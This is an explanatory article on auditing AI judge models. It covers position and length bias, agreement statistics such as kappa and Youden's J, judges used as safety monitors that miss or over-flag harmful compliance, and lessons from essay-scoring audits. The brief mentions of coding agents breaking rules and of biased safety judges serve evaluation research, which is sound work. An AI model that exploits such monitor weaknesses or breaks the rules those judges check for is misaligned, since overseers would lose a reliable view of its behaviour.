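# Auditing the reliability of AI judge models across providers

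## What is a judge model, and what does a reliability audit of one test?

A judge model is a language model that grades, classifies or compares the outputs of other systems, usually other language models. Researchers and companies use judge models when no program can check an answer and paying people to read every answer would cost too much. In a reliability audit, the auditor gives one or more judges a fixed set of material, changes one condition at a time, and measures how much the judges' answers change and how well they match an external standard. If the judges come from several companies, the auditor also has to show that differences in the results come from the judges rather than from how each company serves its model.

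The task looks simple from the judge's side. A *pairwise* prompt shows two responses to one request and asks for a choice:

> Below are a request and two responses. Decide which response helps the person more. Explain why in one sentence, then end with a single letter: A, B, or T for a tie.
>
> Request: How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?
>
> Response A: Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water.
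>
> Response B: Boiling times depend on altitude, egg size and personal taste.

A judge might write that only one response contains a usable time, and finish with the letter A. That letter is the *verdict*: what is left of the judge's answer once a small program, the parser, has picked it out of the text. A *pointwise* prompt shows a single response and asks for a score or a label:

> Rate the response from 1 (no help) to 5 (a full answer). Reply with the number only.
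>
> The request: How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?
>
> The response: Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water.

Here the verdict is a number, such as 4. An *item* is one thing to judge, either a request with one response (pointwise) or a request with two (pairwise). Prompts used in practice are not much more elaborate. The pairwise example roughly follows the prompt that Han and Kim (2026) used in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. That prompt allows up to three sentences of reasons before the final line.

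To check a verdict, an auditor needs a *reference label* for the same item, which can be a human vote, an expert's score or a verifiable answer. Adding up a judge's verdicts over many items produces a *system ranking*, which orders the evaluated systems from best to worst. Most readers of an evaluation see the ranking but not the individual verdicts.

### Where judges work, and how one bias spreads

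Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and published the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and built Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

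Judges then spread faster than checks on them did. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a judge model. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers compared the judge with human ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for long-form text. Half of the papers in a hand-annotated sample used judges, and a fifth of those relied on them for some qualities that no human had rated.

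Judge models do more than score systems for papers and leaderboards. They also supply feedback for training models and help build datasets, where their labels can determine which examples a developer keeps (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). In safety benchmarks, judges are often used to determine whether a model complied with a harmful request. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on several such benchmarks in *Judge Reliability Harness*. Companies also use judges to evaluate their own products. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments, including at the delivery company DoorDash, which uses language models to evaluate its search pages.

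A biased judge distorts all of these results because its error repeats. A human grader's careless mistakes vary in direction and largely cancel out over a thousand items. When a judge consistently favors one style of answer, adding more items only makes the wrong result look more precise. Han and Kim had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had human votes. The rank correlation between a judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending only on the judge. Human voters placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, while two newer Anthropic models, acting as judges, placed it fourth. This doesn't prove the voters right, but a reader who saw only one of the two rankings would have mistaken information about the judge for information about the systems.

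In safety work, the same effect changes how dangerous a model appears. During the development of *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, two OpenAI models judged the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt. GPT-4o classified 12.1% of the turns as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 classified 4.7% as compliance. They agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but in all 14 disagreements about whether an attack had succeeded, GPT-4o counted it as a success and GPT-5.2 did not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that an attack may score higher merely because it produces more of the outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The problem is worse for a developer who filters training data with such a judge, because the bias passes into the next model and can't be corrected there by recalculating the results.

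### Reliability and validity

A judge is *reliable* if it returns the same verdict under conditions that should not matter, and *valid* if it returns the right verdict. Suppose a judge answers A to every pairwise prompt. If it receives 100 items twice each, its *repeat agreement*, the share of identical requests that get the same verdict again, is 100%. If human voters preferred the response in position A on 50 of the 100 items, the judge matches them half the time, as expected by chance. Its *chance-corrected agreement* (kappa), which counts only agreement beyond what two raters with these label frequencies would reach by chance, is therefore zero. If the two responses in every item are then swapped, the judge still answers A, so it picks the opposite system all 100 times.

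This is pure *position bias*, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues describe the same imaginary judge, and among 21 real judges they found two that had both near-perfect repeat agreement and marked position bias.

Measurement theory, as Chehbouni and colleagues summarise it, assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Position bias is hard to classify this way because it is systematic, yet it looks like unreliability when the verdict changes with the order of the responses, which should be irrelevant. An auditor can expose it by swapping the responses, but not by repeating the same request.

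A judge can pass the swap test and still give worthless verdicts. For example, a judge that always picked the response whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet would give the same verdict after repetition and reordering. To test whether judges also respond to changes that matter, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made two kinds of edit to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the phrasing, while others changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence, with human annotators confirming the direction of the change. At matched settings, seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the phrasing edits, so a check for stability alone would have passed them all, but they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

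Dev and colleagues built both kinds of test into their software and found no judge that was reliable on every benchmark, although their samples were small. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of 16 AI agent transcripts that the researchers had edited to satisfy the scoring rules, but only 11 of 16 that they had edited to include a violation. A benchmark made up mostly of transcripts without violations would hide that weakness.

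Agreement with human labels is not enough by itself to show that a judge is reliable. Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of the two responses, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could earn a good part of its score on such items without being able to assess quality.

Scores have their own systematic error, *severity*, which is how far a judge's scores lie, on average, below or above the reference scores for the same items. If experienced cooks would give the egg answer a 5 and the judge gives it a 4, and the same one-point gap recurs on every item, the judge ranks the items correctly but still fails some that should have passed. Correlation cannot detect this error. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the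 human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so they were nearly interchangeable by that measure, but their severities spanned 219 points.

Exam statisticians have a model that separates a harsh rater from a weak essay, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to judges of text summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

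The left side is the log odds that a rater gives the next higher score rather than the current one. Those odds rise with the quality θ of summary *i*. They fall with the severity ρ of rater *r*, the strictness δ of the dimension being judged (such as fluency), and the height τ of the step on the scale. Since θ and ρ enter with opposite signs, a harsher judge and a weaker set of summaries have the same effect on the scores. Distinguishing between them requires other raters' scores on the same items, or reference scores.

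### What can move a verdict

A score can change when the judge is replaced, even if every response stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The new score may reflect a more capable judge, a different bias, an unlucky choice of items or a quirk in the software that reads the verdicts.

Three more terms help to sort the causes. The *provider* is the organisation that developed the model. The *host* runs the servers that answer the request and may be a different company. For example, Sunkavalli reached models from Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team and Amazon through one Amazon service, Bedrock. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A model name with a date, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, normally refers to one snapshot, while a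 name without a date may refer to different versions over time.

An audit has to keep seven sources of variation apart.

| Source | What differs | An observed case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The model that reads the item | On the same comparisons, the share of ties ran from 11.6% to 22.1% across five judges (Han and Kim) |
| Item | The requests and responses | A different judge came first on each of three pairwise datasets (Yang, Hou and Yang) |
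| Prompt wording | The instructions and scoring guide | After a paraphrase, the order of judges by severity held up well in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) and much less well in English (0.56) (Sunkavalli) |
| Response order | Which response comes first | A swap changed the outcome on 10.6% to 21.5% of comparisons, depending on the judge (Han and Kim) |
| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), reasoning effort, limit on output length | A limit of 300 tokens, or word pieces, cut some judges' answers short in a trial run (Han and Kim) |
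| Host | Server software and hardware | Comparisons of model versions could not separate new weights from changes in the serving software (Sunkavalli) |
| Moment of the call | Random sampling, updates, withdrawals | Three rounds of judging gave identical results on 80.7% of items for one judge and on all items for another (Han and Kim) |

The auditor's own software can introduce errors that seem to come from the judge. In an experiment where two judges debated each item, Yang, Hou and Yang found that their program had recorded every unreadable first-round answer as a vote for A. It had not stored the raw answers, so they could not tell how many of the votes for A were real. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask anyone who uses a judge to document the model's version and access date, its settings, the prompt structure and the rule that turns answers into a final score.

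### Why providers are harder to compare than models on one machine

An auditor who runs two open-weight models on one machine can keep nearly everything in the table constant. The weights are files on a disk, and the same software runs both models at the same temperature and random seed. The auditor can also rerun the whole experiment a year later.

Auditors lose much of that control with hosted models. Of the five judges in Han and Kim's study, two accepted a temperature of zero and three did not support the setting at all. Each provider had its own reasoning control, and the levels do not correspond across providers. The limit on output length also worked differently, because reasoning counted toward it for some models. Two of the Anthropic judges refused a small number of requests that every other judge answered, so the judges did not all score quite the same items. Hosted models can also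 change or disappear. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli used an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items that each judge re-scores on a schedule. This revealed the withdrawal of one judge halfway through the study.

The choice of models also causes problems. Comparing one provider's largest model with another's cheapest gives little evidence about the providers, so Han and Kim used one low-cost model from each of three companies for their cross-provider tests. Those companies had also built most of the systems under evaluation, so dropping every comparison that involved a judge's own provider would have removed between 31% and 63% of the sample.

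Han and Kim could not tell whether their weakest judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did poorly because of the model or because of its setting. It produced the ranking with a correlation of only 0.17, but it ran with reasoning switched off, while two of the Anthropic judges ran with reasoning at low effort.

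## Which numbers describe how reliable a judge is?

GPT-6 Luna's 0.17 is a correlation between two rankings, and an auditor can compute half a dozen other numbers from the same verdicts. A judge often scores well on some of them and poorly on others. Another judge in Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave identical results on every repeated item, yet its kappa with the human votes was only 0.30. Which number matters depends on the judge's intended use.

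| Measure | Definition | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of items on which the verdict equals the reference label | Whether a judge deserves a closer look at all |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance between two raters | Whether the judge can replace a human rater item by item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance for any number of raters, also on ordered scales | Whether several judges, or several runs of one judge, are interchangeable |
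| Repeat agreement | Share of items with the same verdict when the identical request goes out again | How many calls to buy per item |
| Position flip rate | Share of items on which the verdict changes sides after a swap | Whether to run every item in both orders |
| Position preference | Distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half | Whether a fixed order would favour one system |
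| Sensitivity, specificity, Youden's J | Share of failures caught, share of sound responses cleared, and their sum minus one | Which judge to use for comparing failure rates |
| Rank correlation | Agreement on the order of the evaluated systems | Whether to publish a leaderboard |

### Agreement with the reference labels

To illustrate the calculations, this invented example has people and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of responses. Each cell gives the number of pairs.

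| Human vote | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| Tie | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 49 | 2 | 100 |

The judge matched the human vote on 70 of 100 pairs (34 + 34 + 2), so raw agreement is 70%. Researchers often drop the pairs that people called a tie. Here, that leaves 68 matches in 80 pairs, so the same verdicts give 85% agreement.

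Cohen's kappa corrects for luck as follows:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at their usual frequencies without looking at the items. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.40 × 0.49 + 0.40 × 0.49 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.396, which makes kappa 0.50. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the 80 pairs without a human tie, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70.

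Ties need this much attention because a tie is correct when two answers are equivalent but loses information when one is better. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and other signs of sourcing. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the worse but better-cited answer in 50.5% of one set of close comparisons. Strict prompts reduced that to zero, but they also produced ties on pairs where human annotators had confirmed a real difference in quality. An auditor who drops the judge's ties before computing agreement will not detect this loss of information.

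Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha nearly equals kappa (it is also 0.50 in the example). Alpha can also handle a third judge, missing verdicts, and scores on a scale, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For scores, many researchers report a correlation instead, but *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, notes that a correlation can't show whether one judge is harsher than another.

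Some coefficients borrowed from exam statistics mostly describe the items, though they look like properties of the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short answers with known correct marks and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them against ten-point checklists. KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.5223 on the judge's marks and 0.5231 on the correct ones. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. An auditor who has correct labels can make the same check by computing the coefficient on them too, and if the value is the same, it is no evidence about the judge.

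### Repetition and order

Repeat agreement is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a judge is run again, but not every study reports it that way. Norman and colleagues measure test–retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs, so their 0.99 does not mean that 99% of verdicts were unchanged.

The two measures of order effects also differ, though both come from swapping the responses. Let $f_1$ be the share of items on which the judge picks whatever stands first, both times, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks whatever stands second, both times. Leaving ties aside:

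$$\text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2 \qquad\qquad |P(\text{A wins}) - 0.5| = \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}$$

The second formula holds because a judge that picks the same response in both orders picks slot A once and slot B once, so those items cancel out. With $f_1$ at 10% and $f_2$ at 2%, the flip rate is 0.12 and the position preference is 0.04. A judge could flip on 40% of items, evenly in both directions, and show no position preference. Random variation also flips verdicts, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the repeat agreement.

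### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest study to combine these measures is *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in 118 runs, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. All judges ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or minimized where the provider allowed it. The test items came from MT-Bench, which has comparisons with expert votes, JudgeBench, which has items with an objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and RewardBench, which has pairs in which one response is marked as better. The researchers also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on each MT-Bench and JudgeBench item, with the responses in both orders.

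| Benchmark | Items | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.465, 5th |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.283, 20th |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.769, 17th |

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

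The paper reports no confidence intervals, on the grounds that its agreement figures cover every item in each benchmark. That is reasonable for describing those 350 or 2,391 items, but anyone choosing a judge wants to know how it will do on others. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, so the judge ranked fifth could easily have been tenth. The JudgeBench result is harder to dismiss, because Llama's kappa was 0.283 and the best judge's was 0.875. This suggests that a judge can follow human taste fairly well and still be poor at recognising correct answers.

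The study's other main result is that the two judges mentioned earlier were repeatable but order-dependent. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest alpha of 0.992 and a reported position bias of 0.192. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.988 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox.

The reported biases, though, are larger than the formula above allows. Position preference can't exceed half the flip rate, so the limit is 0.095 for Qwen, whose flip rate was 0.189, and 0.061 for Flash, whose flip rate was 0.122. Ties may explain the discrepancy if they were kept in the denominator. In that case, a judge that has no position preference but calls 20% of comparisons a tie has P(A wins) = 0.40, and so an apparent bias of 0.10. The flip rates are safer evidence, and they support the paradox on their own. Qwen changed its verdict after a swap on 19%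 of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. It hardly ever changed its verdict when the request stayed the same, so chance can't account for those flips.

From these results Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
2. Run every item in both orders and report |P(A wins) − 0.5|.
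3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with response caching off, so that the provider or the software can't simply return a stored answer.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one built on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fourth step is most often missing elsewhere, and Llama's fall is a good reason to include it. For the second and fifth steps, an auditor should also report the flip rate and state how ties were handled, since a judge could otherwise fail the 0.10 threshold merely for being undecided. The third step assumes that every judge accepts a temperature of 0, but three of Han and Kim's five judges did not.

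### How much of the kappa gap comes from ties?

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this kappa deflation and attribute it to luck, which they put at about one third for three balanced labels. The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 0.849, and with chance at one third that gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.77$$

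The paper reports 0.511. To get from 0.849 to 0.511, luck would have to produce 69% agreement, far more than three balanced labels allow.

The paper's definitions suggest another explanation. Raw agreement excludes every item that people called a tie. The definition of kappa doesn't mention this exclusion, so kappa apparently covers all the items, and picking a winner where people saw a tie counts as an error. The invented judge above shows the same pattern, with 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.50. When both figures use the same 80 pairs, the gap shrinks from 35 points to 15.

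Older data on the same benchmark fit this reading. Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and the experts, but 66% when they included ties. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, within the range that Norman and colleagues report. Including ties also lowers agreement among the experts from 81% to 63%, so the "deflation" from the original agreement figure to kappa would be about 37 points for two humans as well.

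RewardBench provides a further check because each item has a designated better response, with no human ties. If chance agreement is one half, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 gives a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.898. The same calculation comes within 0.05 of the reported kappa for all 21 judges. On JudgeBench, it differs from the reported kappa by up to 0.09.

This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report kappa with the ties removed. If it is right, much of the 34-to-41-point gap reflects how judges and people use the tie option. The advice to report kappa still stands, but subtracting 40 points from a published agreement rate is not a reliable way to estimate it.

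### Measuring a preference for length

Norman and colleagues also report that judges' preference for longer responses has almost disappeared. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two responses with the verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. However, these correlations do not control for quality. Where longer responses are better, a good judge should choose them more often, so a correlation of zero would suggest a bias against length.

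*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that length correlates at 0.79 with the human score on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Correcting the judge for length there, as if it were a bias, made it worse at finding the best summaries. MT-Bench has a related weakness. Chen and colleagues predicted two thirds of its human votes from surface features that include length, so a judge's agreement with those votes may partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

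One remedy is to compare the judge with people on the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than the human one, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. When annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. If the items have correct answers, an auditor can use the measure in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026):

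$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{correct answer longer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{correct answer shorter}}$$

Controlled edits give stronger evidence, because the auditor decides what changes. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each picked the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 picked it only 8.7% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also includes pairs in which the longer response is more complete. A judge that always picks the shorter answer would pass the padding test but fail on these pairs.

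*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used controlled edits to test five language-model judges from 2026. It found length bias in all five, while position bias had almost disappeared. Norman and colleagues' study found nearly the opposite. The two studies used different judges and tests, but on length, the edited pairs deserve more weight than a raw correlation.

### When failures are rare

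In safety tests and product monitoring, a judge usually answers a yes-or-no question, and the correct answer is nearly always no. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, runs 21 such judges on its products, each checking for one kind of failure, such as flattery or a mathematical error. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of these judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, and 24 were correct. Their *precision*, the share of flags that point to a real failure, was 0.6%.

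Accuracy would not have revealed this, because most of the verdicts were correct passes. The 21 evaluators each judged 2,482 cases, giving 52,122 verdicts, of which about 92% were correct. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have been about 99.9% accurate.

The team then made the scoring guides less strict and chose a judge model for each evaluator separately. For 16 of the 21 evaluators, it also raised a flag only if three to five runs of the judge failed the response. The new suite raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 49%. Its accuracy was again about 99.9%, about the same as that of a suite that never raises a flag.

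The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because the team checked the old flags partly by fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, and had tuned the evaluators on the same cases. The new suite also caught all 570 failures in another set, but those were written to be unmistakable, so the result doesn't show how many moderate failures it misses.

A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on the base rate of failures. If one response in 1,000 is bad and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it raises about ten false alarms for every real failure. Precision is the right number for MagicSchool's analysts, who have to read the flags. But it falls as failures become rarer, even when the judge stays the same, so it is a poor basis for comparing judges tested on different data.

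Sensitivity and specificity avoid this by treating failures and sound responses separately:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{failures flagged}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{sound responses cleared}}{\text{all sound responses}}$$

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests. (Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges identically.) Suppose a system truly fails on a share *x* of requests. The judge will report the share

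$$y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$$

and if two systems differ by Δ*x*, their reported rates differ by *J* · Δ*x*. A judge with a J of 0.5 halves every real difference.

Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but A has the higher Youden's J (the sum of the two rates minus 1), 0.61 against 0.49. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference between systems. If two systems fail on 10% and 20% of requests, the measured gap will be about 6 points with A and 5 with B. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) found the best judge for ranking five systems 75% of the time, against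 68% when selecting by accuracy.

J has two limitations. Collot and colleagues assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every system, which is false if the judge favours its own provider's models. J also doesn't account for random variation. If two systems have failure rates of 1% and 2%, judge A's many false alarms add so much variation that judge B would need slightly fewer responses to tell the systems apart, despite its lower J.

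Kappa is controversial here because it can be near zero while raw agreement is high. Suppose people flag 10 responses in 1,000 and the judge flags 10 different ones. Raw agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01, and kappa is the better description because the judge and the people never agreed on a violation. With labels this rare, kappa drops below zero only if they share almost no flags. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on two rare violations. It attributes these values largely to the violations' rarity, which understates how poorly the judge matched the annotators.

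Rarity does make the estimate unreliable, because it rests on a handful of cases. Some researchers switch to coefficients that skewed labels affect less. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used one called PABAK to check their human annotators. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it would be 0.96 for the pair that never agreed on a violation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and alpha together, which is better. Printing the four counts behind them is better still, because readers can use those counts to compute any of these measures.

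The counts also show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Zhu's judge got 4.72% of its marks wrong overall. It credited 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark applied to its scores would let through too many answers.

### From verdicts to rankings

For a leaderboard, the relevant number is how well the judge's order of the systems matches the reference order. Kendall's tau counts pairs of systems:

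$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for tied ranks. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses tau-b together with Spearman's rho, which correlates the rank numbers themselves. Tau is easier to convert into a count of misordered pairs of systems. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the difference between 0.889 and 0.667 in Han and Kim's results means four more pairs in the wrong order.

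A judge can rank systems accurately even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) used a judge to rate how relevant documents were to search queries. Its ratings differed from the reference ratings on individual documents, but the resulting rankings of sixteen search systems matched the reference rankings with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93. Researchers in that field commonly treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9. This threshold is stricter for short lists, since it permits six reversed pairs out of 120 with sixteen systems but only one out of 36 with nine.

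Errors that consistently favour one system do not cancel out, and an acceptable kappa over the whole set of items will not reveal them. An auditor who wants to publish a ranking therefore also has to compute agreement separately for each system.

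## What did audits of essay-scoring machines teach?

Testing companies ran into errors of this kind long before language models could grade text. Their essay-scoring engines measured features such as length and vocabulary, and a statistical model used those features to predict the mark a human rater would give. Exam results depended on the engines, so critics examined the audits as closely as the software, and much of what they found applies to judge models.

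### People and machines with different targets

In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine commercial scoring engines with human raters, using data from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. The data included 22,029 pieces of student writing from six US states, in eight sets with different questions and scoring guides. The final test used 4,343 of these pieces. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines scored much as people did, and a university press release included the phrase "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

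Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, a reprint of an article from 2013, objects that the people and the machines had different targets. The study compared each human rater with the other one, but it compared each engine with the *resolved score*, the official mark that the exam's rules produced from the two ratings. In four of the eight sets, with 55% of the essays, the resolved score was simply the higher of the two. An engine could profit from that rule by leaning upward in doubtful cases. On set 5, the two raters gave the same mark to 59% of the essays, while the median engine matched the resolved score on 68%. That looks like a win for the machines, but the raters matched the resolved score on 77% and 79%. (Those figures flatter the raters, since their own marks went into the target.)

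Only set 2 allowed a like-for-like comparison between the engines and a human rater, because its resolved score was the first rater's mark. For content and style, the second rater matched that score on 76% of the essays, and the engines matched it on 55% to 70%.

Perelman's own comparisons aren't always fair to the engines, though. On set 1 the resolved score was usually the sum of two marks on a six-step scale. People had to agree on one of six values, while an engine had to hit one of eleven, which explains part of the gap between their exact agreement of 64% and the engines' 31% to 47%. Correlation is less sensitive to this, but it needs a correction too, because a sum of two marks contains less random error than a single mark. If two equally good raters correlate at *r*, a third rater of the same quality should correlate with their sum at

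$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

The two raters of set 1 correlated at 0.73, so by the formula a third rater should correlate at about 0.785 with their combined score. The median engine reached 0.80. For sets 7 and 8, which also combined two ratings, the formula gives 0.78 and 0.68, and the median engines reached 0.78 and 0.70. On these three sets, the typical engine ordered the essays about as well as one more human rater would have, which is a better result than Perelman concedes but falls short of the claim in the press release.

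An audit of judge models has the same problem whenever its reference label combines several people's votes. The auditor should then test a single person against the same label used to test the judge, after removing that person's vote from it.

Perelman also doubted that the study had measured essay scoring at all. Half the sets contained short answers about a text, and two of those sets came from reading tests. One question was about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the raters' notes listed eight. Perelman, who had taken only one programming class, in 1967, thought he could write a program that scored such answers well by counting key phrases.

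His last complaint was that Shermis and Hamner reported no significance test for any of their 405 comparisons, which covered nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures. With so many comparisons, some engine will beat the human figure somewhere by luck. Shermis later told a reporter that the large vendors had required that there be no such tests. Anyone who needs a provider's cooperation to test its judge should agree with the provider on the analysis, and on the right to publish it, before testing begins.

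### Acceptance thresholds

Also in 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed rules for deciding when an engine is good enough for a high-stakes exam. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three that became common practice:

- Agreement between engine and human, as a correlation or a quadratic weighted kappa, is at least 0.70.
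- It is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The engine's average lies within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The threshold is 0.70 because its square is about one half, so an engine at that level accounts for about half the variance in the marks. In the Hewlett study, 28 of the engines' 81 weighted kappas fell below the threshold, compared with one of nine for the human raters. Weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of steps on the scale, so the threshold is not equally strict for every scale.

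The third rule limits severity, and a formula that Casabianca and colleagues use shows why severity needs a rule of its own:

$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \rho^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2$$

PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean-squared error) is 1 if the engine perfectly predicts the average mark that many human raters would give each essay, and 0 if it does no better than giving every essay the overall average. ρ is the correlation between the engine's scores and those average human marks, and γ equals 1 when the engine's scores have the best possible spread. δ measures severity as the difference between the engine's average score and the human average, in standard deviations. An offset of 0.15 lowers PRMSE by only 0.02, but an offset of one standard deviation lowers it by 1, which cancels out even a perfect correlation.

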